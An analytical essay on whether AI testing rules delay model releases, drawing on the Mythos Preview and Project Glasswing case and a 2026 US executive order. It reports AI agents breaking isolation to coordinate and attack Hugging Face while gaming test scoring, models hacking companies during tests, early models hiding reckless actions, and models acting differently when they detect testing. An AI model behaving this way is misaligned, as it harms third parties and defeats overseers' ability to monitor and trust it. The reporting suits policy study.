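# Does Testing Regulation Slow AI Innovation? Unclear Standards and the Pace of Model Releases

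## The argument that testing rules slow AI releases, and the terms it uses

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and several governments now want each new one tested before its public release. The testing rules include both laws and voluntary arrangements. Many people in the industry object that these rules slow AI down, especially when a company can't find out what the tests are, which models must be tested or how long a review will last. Supporters of testing answer that a developer who finds a dangerous ability early can deal with it and release the model, often sooner than a developer who finds it late.

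Both sides use "delay" and "innovation" loosely, so it helps to know what happens to a model between training and release.

### From training to release

Developers begin with pretraining, a long stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. They follow it with post-training, which consists of shorter rounds of training that shape how the model answers, what it refuses and sometimes what it can do. Pre-release testing, which comes next, is the evaluation of a finished or nearly finished model before the developer makes it generally available.

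An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and account checks, that stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. The results matter most when a model is near a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability (in hacking or biology, for instance) at which extra safeguards or reviews apply.

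Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that developers go through a cycle of testing a model, fixing the problems they find and testing again before they decide whether to release it. The weeks that a company attributes to "testing" therefore include repairs, some of which it would have wanted to make anyway.

Once the developer decides to release a model, it may choose a staged release, giving the model first to a few selected users and later to everyone. A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a model before its general release. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers can't recall these models once they are published, so any testing meant to prevent harm has to come first. Developers usually publish a system card with a release, which reports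 the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

The tester can be the developer itself, an outside organisation or a government. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major labs already test before release and also bring in third parties, though he doubts that these tests constrain the labs. A rule that requires tests therefore adds only the days beyond those the company would have spent on testing anyway.

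The US Commerce Department has a testing centre called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

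### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that testing rules slow AI down may mean that testing takes time, that unclear rules cause further delay, or that secret rules favour the companies that have seen them. These claims need different evidence and have different remedies, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

Few dispute that testing takes time, but how much it takes is an open question. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio cut back its assessment and got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often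 get 10 to 14 days' notice. So outside evaluators currently have to fit their work to the launch date, and there's little sign that their tests delay releases. A law that guaranteed them 20 business days would add about four weeks for one round of testing, or less if they worked alongside the in-house team.

Regulatory uncertainty is a separate source of delay. It means not knowing what a rule requires, how long a review will take, or who decides. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) says a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face a review. She also wants the government to state how long a review can last, what happens when the time runs out, and how a developer can appeal.

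The argument depends heavily on how the rules define their terms. In the US executive order of June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking ability passes a government threshold, and a company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its model is covered. European law handles this problem with harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law it supports. Until such a standard exists, each company has to work out for itself what compliance means.

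The complaint tends to leave out another cause of delay, a shortage of testers. Even a short, clear test produces a queue if nobody is free to run it. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that lobbies for independent verification, told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Emma Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers who could evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Money and training would eventually ease this shortage, but clearer rules would not.

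Testing itself, uncertainty about the rule, and a shortage of testers can each delay a release. These causes can occur together, and a company that announces a delay rarely says how many days each one added.

Keeping the testing framework secret raises a question about competition more than about delay. The White House has not published the framework, which grew out of the June order, but previewed it to a selected group of companies. Most smaller and open-source developers were not included. More than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Public Citizen, asked for publication, according to The Next Web's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). They argue that companies that know a review's parameters can build for them, while others have to guess.

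The Next Web notes that a government can publish who reviews a model, and on what timetable, while keeping the contents of the tests secret. According to De Mooy, American export controls have worked roughly this way for decades, with the government publishing the thresholds for encryption and computing hardware but keeping its assessment methods classified. Keeping the tests secret would address the best argument against publishing a framework, which is that attackers could learn from it what the government checks and what it doesn't.

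Secrecy about the rules could harm competition without delaying the average frontier model. If the largest labs know the rules and pass quickly, the best models are released on time and only the challengers fall behind.

### The industry's argument

Set out in steps, the argument against unclear testing rules goes like this:

1. A company cannot prepare for a standard it does not know.
2. A company that cannot prepare waits for an answer, names a later launch date than it needs, or holds back part of what it has built.
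3. Waiting costs users the benefit of the model and gives rivals time to catch up.
4. So an unclear rule costs more than the testing it calls for.

David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, objected more broadly in August 2026, writing that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He said it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026) reports the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks's objection would apply even to a rule that every company understood perfectly. But queues result mainly from a shortage of testers, so more testers would address much of his objection.

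The complaint specifically about uncertainty came up in June, when the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's top models. Executives and researchers said that using export controls to address a safety concern could leave companies unsure about deploying frontier AI at all, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

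Some support for the argument comes from people who want more regulation. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours mandatory testing, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he grants that rules can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, and that regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs. He says he held off backing binding rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew which tests would catch the real dangers.

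Delaying a model's release may harm the people who would use it. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years afterwards. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he expects, even a month's delay would harm some patients. Kahn reports that the British government has been studying how losing access to the top American models would hurt the country, partly out of concern that even brief delays could reduce productivity.

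Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay substantial because the American labs are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors seem not to have minded. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, but index funds also had to buy the stock then, so the rise is not clear evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

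People who make the argument about rivals often leave out that a company loses ground only to competitors who escape the same rule. If every American lab waits four weeks, none falls behind another, and the remaining worry is China. Sacks says that China will not adopt the same constraints. But a commentary in the Observer points out that China already requires security assessments for certain generative AI services, even if its regulators care more about content and social stability than about loss of control over AI.

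### A worked example: a shorter review that costs more

When developers don't know what a testing rule requires, whether they delay a release depends on how much they would lose by missing the planned date.

A company has finished a model and must send it through a review. Review A always takes 30 days. Review B takes 10 days with probability 0.8 and 60 days with probability 0.2, so on average it takes

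0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 days.

The company must announce a launch date, and it never launches before that date. It loses 1 unit for each day it waits, plus another 5 for each day past the announced date.

Under Review A the company announces day 30 and launches on day 30, at a cost of 30. Under Review B it might announce day 10. Four times in five this works and costs 10. One time in five the review runs to day 60, which means 60 for the waiting and 5 × 50 = 250 for the slip, or 310 in all. The average is

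0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 310 = 8 + 62 = 70.

If the company announces day 60 instead, it never misses the date but always waits 60 days. Dates in between don't help. Moving the announced date one day later adds a day of waiting in the 80% of cases where the review ends early, for an average increase of 0.8, and removes a day of penalty in the other 20%, for an average reduction of 1 (0.2 × 5). Because the reduction is larger, the company should announce day 60.

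Review B is therefore ten days shorter on average but delays the release twice as long. Testing takes an average of 20 of the 60 days. For the other 40, the model has passed its review and waits to be released, because the company didn't dare to promise an earlier date.

The result depends on *p*, the penalty for each day the release slips past the announced date. Announcing day 10 gives an average loss of 20 + 10*p*, while announcing day 60 gives a loss of 60 regardless of *p*.

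| Penalty per day late (*p*) | Best date to announce | Average launch day under B | Average cost of B | Cost of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | day 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | day 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | day 10 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | day 10 or day 60, equally good | 20 or 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 5 or more | day 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

With a penalty below 1, the company prefers Review B, the unpredictable one. Between 1 and 4, it prefers Review A, although the public would get the model sooner under Review B, on day 20 on average instead of day 30. Uncertainty delays the release only when the penalty is above 4. A company that can launch at any time and has promised no one a date is near the top of the table, while one that has signed contracts around a launch, or whose customers have rebuilt their systems in expectation of it, is further down.

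De Mooy proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. If the government caps Review B at 30 days and keeps the penalty at 5, the company announces day 30 and its total is 30, the same as under Review A. But one review in five then ends before the testers have finished, and the models in those reviews may well be the ones that most needed the extra time.

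### The argument for testing early

The reply from supporters of testing also has steps:

1. A danger found early is cheaper to fix than one found late.
2. A developer who has tested a model knows which safeguards it needs, and can release it with them.
3. An accident would bring harsher rules, and with them longer delays.
4. So testing costs some days now and saves more of them later.

Two pauses in AI training in the summer of 2026, neither required by a testing law, are evidence that finding problems late can delay development. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and that some of its largest runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI also gave as a reason that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's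 own safety framework. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

These cases only partly support the argument, because several of that summer's accidents happened during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a Google model that hacked into three companies during a test of its hacking skills, and a Meta model that reached the internet through a misconfiguration in a cybersecurity test. Anthropic found break-ins of its own at three organisations by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. Early testing therefore helps only if the tester can also contain the model, and a rule that required more tests in a short time could cause more accidents of this kind.

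Releasing a model with the right safeguards depends on tests that show how it will behave outside them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from results beyond the specific test settings. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Evaluators still count test results among the best evidence available, and the results seem more reliable for showing what a model can do than what it will do. That would make the argument for relying on tests stronger for hacking and biology than for loss of control.

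The prediction about harsher rules has come half true. The accidents led to demands for stricter rules within weeks, but it is unclear whether they will lead to the rules themselves. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Anthropic circulated a bill that would let the government stop a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. But the Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight (Bloomberg, *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

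The two arguments are largely compatible. The case for early testing doesn't depend on vague rules, and Amodei wants any power to block a release limited to four named risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. A person could think that testing justifies a delay of 20 or 30 days and also that unclear rules have no benefit. The main disagreement is with people who, like Sacks, object to having an approval process at all.

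### Slower release, slower development, less innovation

A release slows when the public gets a finished model later. Development slows when the developer takes longer to build the next, more capable model. Innovation falls when there are fewer useful new models, products that other firms build on them, or companies. Critics of testing rules often show that the rules delay releases and then conclude that they reduce innovation.

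Delaying a model's release does not necessarily delay development, because the developer can use the unreleased model to help build its successor during the review. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before doing this with each new frontier model, and wants Congress to make all frontier labs wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company's plans. The promise would be pointless if a delayed release already held up development. Delaying development does not necessarily delay releases either. Anthropic postponed a training run that autumn and still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. Drug regulation deliberately separates development from release, and the commentary in the Observer recommends the same for AI, with laboratories free to continue their work but a barrier between the laboratory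 and the market.

To measure how much testing slows a release, one would count the days between when a developer considers a model finished and when anyone can use it, and split them into days waiting for a tester, days under test and days waiting for a decision. The release date is public, but the date the developer considered the model finished usually isn't, and a company that wants to blame a regulator has an incentive to claim an early one.

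Slower development would show up in how fast capabilities improve from one model to the next. METR, an evaluation nonprofit that Anthropic allowed to examine its internal data and interview its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A testing rule that slowed development should lower that rate. Announced delays are much weaker evidence, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it postponed. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that some part of the schedule did change, because the company's stock market prospectus had also disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

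Innovation is the hardest to measure. Researchers can compare the numbers of new developers and products, and the amount of research spending, before and after a rule, but AI has grown so fast that nearly all of these figures rise regardless of what a government does. Any loss would consist of models that nobody trained and companies that nobody founded. To estimate it, researchers need a comparison group that was not subject to the rule. Economists have used this approach to study other regulated products.

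## Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous capability found before release

The best recent case for testing early is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to release publicly. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model, its most capable up to then, and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. No law required the company to restrict access. Nine weeks later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards.

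### What the tests found

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Until early 2026, Anthropic's models were much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. To see whether that was still true, the company built a test around the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testers collected 50 groups of crashes from an old version of Firefox and gave the model five tries at each group to turn a crash into an exploit that could read and copy a secret.

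Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous top model, had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on the same flaws. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, according to Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. The test was easier than a real attack because the testers had left out the browser's sandbox and its other outer defences. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, but Mythos Preview still beat the older models when the testers removed those bugs.

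The company also used the model to search for vulnerabilities in software that people use. Carlini and colleagues say it found thousands of serious, previously unknown ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

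The figure of "thousands" is partly an extrapolation, since people had checked only a small share of the findings by April. Outside contractors reviewed 198 reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them.

Standard benchmarks were less informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten trials, and the company concluded that Cybench no longer measures much. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities, it scored 0.83, against 0.67 for Opus 4.6. A legal capability threshold defined as a Cybench score would not distinguish Mythos Preview from stronger models, so the government would have to keep replacing the test.

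Outside testers found limits as well. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. It failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Britain's AISI also concluded that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. These results are a lower bound on the model's ability, since it kept improving as testers let it work longer. By late May it had completed both of AISI's attack simulations.

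Anthropic had not trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. So a rule requiring developers to state a model's purpose would not have revealed the danger, and somebody had to test the model to find it.

### Why Anthropic held it back

The testers were most worried that the model could combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. A public release would have given attackers that ability when software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities the model had found.

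Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated bug-finding tools. But they think attackers could gain the advantage in the short run if developers release such models carelessly. A restricted release would give defenders a head start.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out when a model needs extra precautions. Under the policy, the company assessed that catastrophic risks remained low, and it says in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. It withheld the model because of a danger that its tests had revealed.

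### Project Glasswing

The restricted release was called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists work the company expected from them, such as searching their own code for vulnerabilities, testing finished programs without seeing the code, and staging attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

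Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic used automated monitors to detect misuse but did not block requests, because some might be defenders' legitimate work. It relied mainly on choosing its users carefully, which is practical with 50 organisations but not with millions of customers.

In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing after several weeks of work with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This brought the total to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

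Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own systems. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A partner bank used the model to stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

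### Many flaws found, few fixed

Open-source software, whose code is public, is harder to repair because much of it is maintained by volunteers, who have to check each report and write the fix, or patch. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

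| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported vulnerabilities patched | 6% | 12% |

The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, so they overstate what Mythos Preview did alone. Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the vulnerabilities reported to them, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of the ones its models had found.

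Critics think the real result is worse. VulnCheck, a security company that has followed the project since April, counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Over the same two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. The ledger's count is probably too low, since VulnCheck traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, but outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's headline figure of 629. In June, the security expert Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that the data looked odd and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word.

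Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and rejected 19 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Another six were real but minor. Anthropic puts its accuracy at 94.2%, but that figure covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed. More than 3,000 others went to maintainers without this review.

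VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could equally be a sign that the restriction worked, since attacks would also be rare if defenders learned of these flaws first and attackers had no comparable tool.

A shortage of people to check and repair software limited what the delay achieved. Poireault reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Some maintainers had already asked the company in May to send its reports more slowly.

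### From the restricted model to the public one

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Staff had first received an early version of Mythos Preview for internal use on 24 February, 105 days before the public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the gap between the restricted and public models at less than three months.

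Anthropic released a newer model than Mythos Preview in two forms. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, has some safeguards removed. Fable 5, for everyone else, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

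In April, Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first. Before the launch of Fable 5, it also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards in general and not just for one request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic admits that the classifiers also catch harmless requests and says it accepted this to release the model sooner.

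### Did early detection make the release possible?

For most uses, probably yes. The tests told Anthropic which ability was dangerous, so it could restrict that ability and release the rest. A company that had skipped the tests could have launched in April, but it would have been giving attackers the same tool as everyone else. If it had discovered the problem after launch, it might have had to withdraw a model that customers already relied on. (Anthropic's customers found out in June what that is like, when the government's export controls took both new models offline.)

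The tests led to a restriction on hacking that was still in place months later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made an improved Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners. In October it opened a three-tier programme that lets security professionals apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks. Qualified professionals outside Glasswing therefore waited about six months for such broad access, and ordinary users still don't have it.

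As far as anyone can tell, Fable 5's public launch was safe more because classifiers kept people from using the model to attack unpatched software than because defenders had a head start. Less than three weeks before the launch, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities reported to them. If Anthropic had waited for most of the fixes, the model would still have been unreleased in November.

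Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, points out in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a published patch also shows attackers exactly what was wrong. Anyone slow to install it may be worse off than before its release.

The timing gives sceptics some reason for doubt. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like this. Eighteen days later it judged its own to be strong enough. It had been working on them for months, so they were most likely nearly finished in May. But Anthropic both set the standard and decided that it had met it, while other developers were catching up. According to The Decoder, AISI had warned in April that comparable models would probably follow soon.

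None of the three causes of delay explains much of the 63 days. There was no rule to be uncertain about and no sign of a queue for testers, and the main tests were over by 7 April. Most of the time apparently went into building safeguards. A critic could still attribute this delay to testing, since Anthropic would not have waited if it had found nothing. Supporters would attribute it to the dangerous capability, which existed whether or not anyone tested for it.

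### What excluded users lost

Most people went nine weeks without a model that was much better than its predecessors at ordinary work. The payments company Stripe, which tested Fable 5 early, said the model changed a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Even Glasswing partners couldn't use Mythos Preview for work like this, because their terms limited it to security work.

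The 63 days probably overstate the loss that testing caused. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and Fable 5 cost $10, so some potential users could not have afforded the earlier model. Anthropic also expected more demand for Fable 5 than it could easily serve, and planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks until it had more capacity. It might have had to limit access after an April launch too.

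Security teams outside the programme had a more serious complaint, that the partners, which included some of the world's largest technology companies, could repair their products with a tool that smaller competitors couldn't get. For the first weeks, the partners were also limited in what they could share. Anthropic only later let them share findings more widely, including with regulators and open-source maintainers, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The complaint resembles the objection to the White House's unpublished testing framework.

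Excluded organisations could still buy Claude Opus 4.7, which businesses used to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These businesses patched faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code.

After June, the burden shifted to particular professions. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, so a biologist seeking help with harmless research benefited much less from the release than a programmer did.

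The restriction delayed the release of Mythos Preview without holding up development at Anthropic, because staff there had been using versions of the model since February. Those surveyed said it made them about four times as productive, although Anthropic estimates that overall research progress less than doubled.

### Would a legal duty have changed anything?

A law that required pre-release testing would have delayed Mythos Preview by a few days at most, because Anthropic ran the tests anyway and brought in outside testers, including government bodies. A law that required developers to follow their own safety policies would not have kept the model from the public, because Anthropic's policy did not call for withholding it.

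A rule requiring developers to restrict models above a set level of hacking ability would have led to much the same result, if the threshold was up to date. It would also have created the problem the industry complains about, because in April nobody knew how strong the safeguards needed to be, and a regulator would have had to decide with less information than the developer had. If the regulator had taken longer than nine weeks, the public would have waited longer.

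The case for a law is stronger when it comes to other companies. Anthropic's restraint did not bind other developers, and Anthropic expected many of them to have similar models soon. A rival that released one without safeguards would have undone most of the benefit, and a company that fears this has less reason to hold back. A law could also have required an outsider to confirm that the safeguards worked, and required Anthropic to publish enough for people like Schneier to check its numbers. Both would have made the episode better evidence, since most of what the public knows about it comes from Anthropic, which gains from appearing both powerful and careful.

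### Harm before any release review

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the clearest example of harm that a release review would have come too late to prevent. It happened while OpenAI was testing its models, at least one of which was internal, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability on which Mythos Preview had earlier scored highest. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

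The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. The evaluation began on 8 July and the attack on 11 July. METR took no payment for its investigation. The counts are approximate because METR spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

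A rule meant to prevent this would have to cover how developers use and test models internally. Anthropic had taken a step in this direction before it let staff use Mythos Preview widely in February. For the first time, it held a 24-hour review of whether a model might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, but early versions still took reckless actions on rare occasions during testing and internal use, and in a few cases seemed to hide what they had done.

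## The US executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished testing framework

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the Trump administration wanted to examine models like it before they spread. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review for models with dangerous hacking abilities. Officials had finished the framework of detailed rules by 1 August, but the government still hasn't published it.

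### How the review window came to be 30 days

Before the signing, proposals for the length of the review ranged from the 14 days some in the industry wanted to the 90 days allowed in a May draft, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a draft of the order on 21 May and that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He called off the signing hours beforehand because he thought the order might be a "blocker". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he said he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation. David Sacks had reportedly also raised concerns.

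Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. Its 30-day window was shorter than the one in the postponed draft. Lennett calls the two versions nearly identical, while BGR calls the signed order scaled back. Both descriptions could be accurate if the shorter window was the main change.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, just over the 20 that an independent evaluation often needs under AEF-1. A 14-day window would have allowed about half that time. Ninety days would have left time for repairs and a second round of tests, but a company that submitted a model could have lost its lead to one that didn't.

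### The steps of the review

The order's text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government develops classified benchmarks of hacking ability and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer asks whether a model under development is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
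3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government jointly choose those partners, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the order, Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. So early access is meant partly to help defenders, much as it was in Project Glasswing.

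The government's 30 days with a covered model end when the first partners get it, although news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage can last. If a model spent 30 days with the government and then as long with partners as Mythos Preview did (63 days), the public would wait 93 days.

Repairs could add further delay, because the order doesn't specify whether a repaired model needs a new review. Suppose the testers report a serious problem on day 30, the developer takes 14 days to fix it, and the government wants another 30 days with the new version. The partners would then get the model on day 74.

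The order also leaves open what happens after a bad result. It sets no pass mark, gives the government no power to refuse a release and provides no appeal. Under section 5, nobody can enforce its terms in court, so a company whose review ran past 30 days couldn't sue to end it. The company could stop cooperating and release the model anyway, if it was willing to risk the government's reaction.

### How voluntary the review is

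Under a clause in section 3, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new AI models. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, because section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's newest models.

A legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that taking part may be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that declines risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

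The 30-day limit is less useful for planning because nobody can enforce it and the government has other ways to stop a release. A company that would lose heavily from missing a release date therefore has reason to announce a later one.

### What has leaked about the framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials presented the finished version to a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on those meetings.

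*Scoop* (2026), an Axios report, cites sources who say that a covered frontier model is closed-source (its developer keeps the trained parameters private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, though the classified threshold may. If the threshold doesn't either, officials could treat a model as covered because it is dangerous in biology, although the order's definition concerns only hacking.

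The framework leaves out open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release. Nolan points out that this also excludes the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway, so the exclusion matters more for American companies that release open-weight models.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Under the order, a company can ask about a model still under development, which would give it months to prepare. But if officials will look only at a nearly finished model, the company may learn just a few weeks before its planned launch that it faces a review.

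One leaked provision could affect the development of new models as well as their release. During the 30 days, submitted models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", according to Axios. Nolan reads this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If she is right, a company couldn't freely use its new model to help build the next one during the review. But nobody outside the process can check this reading, and the sentence may instead refer to government employees, since the order asks for protection against insider risk when the government handles a model. In that case, the developer's work would go on as usual.

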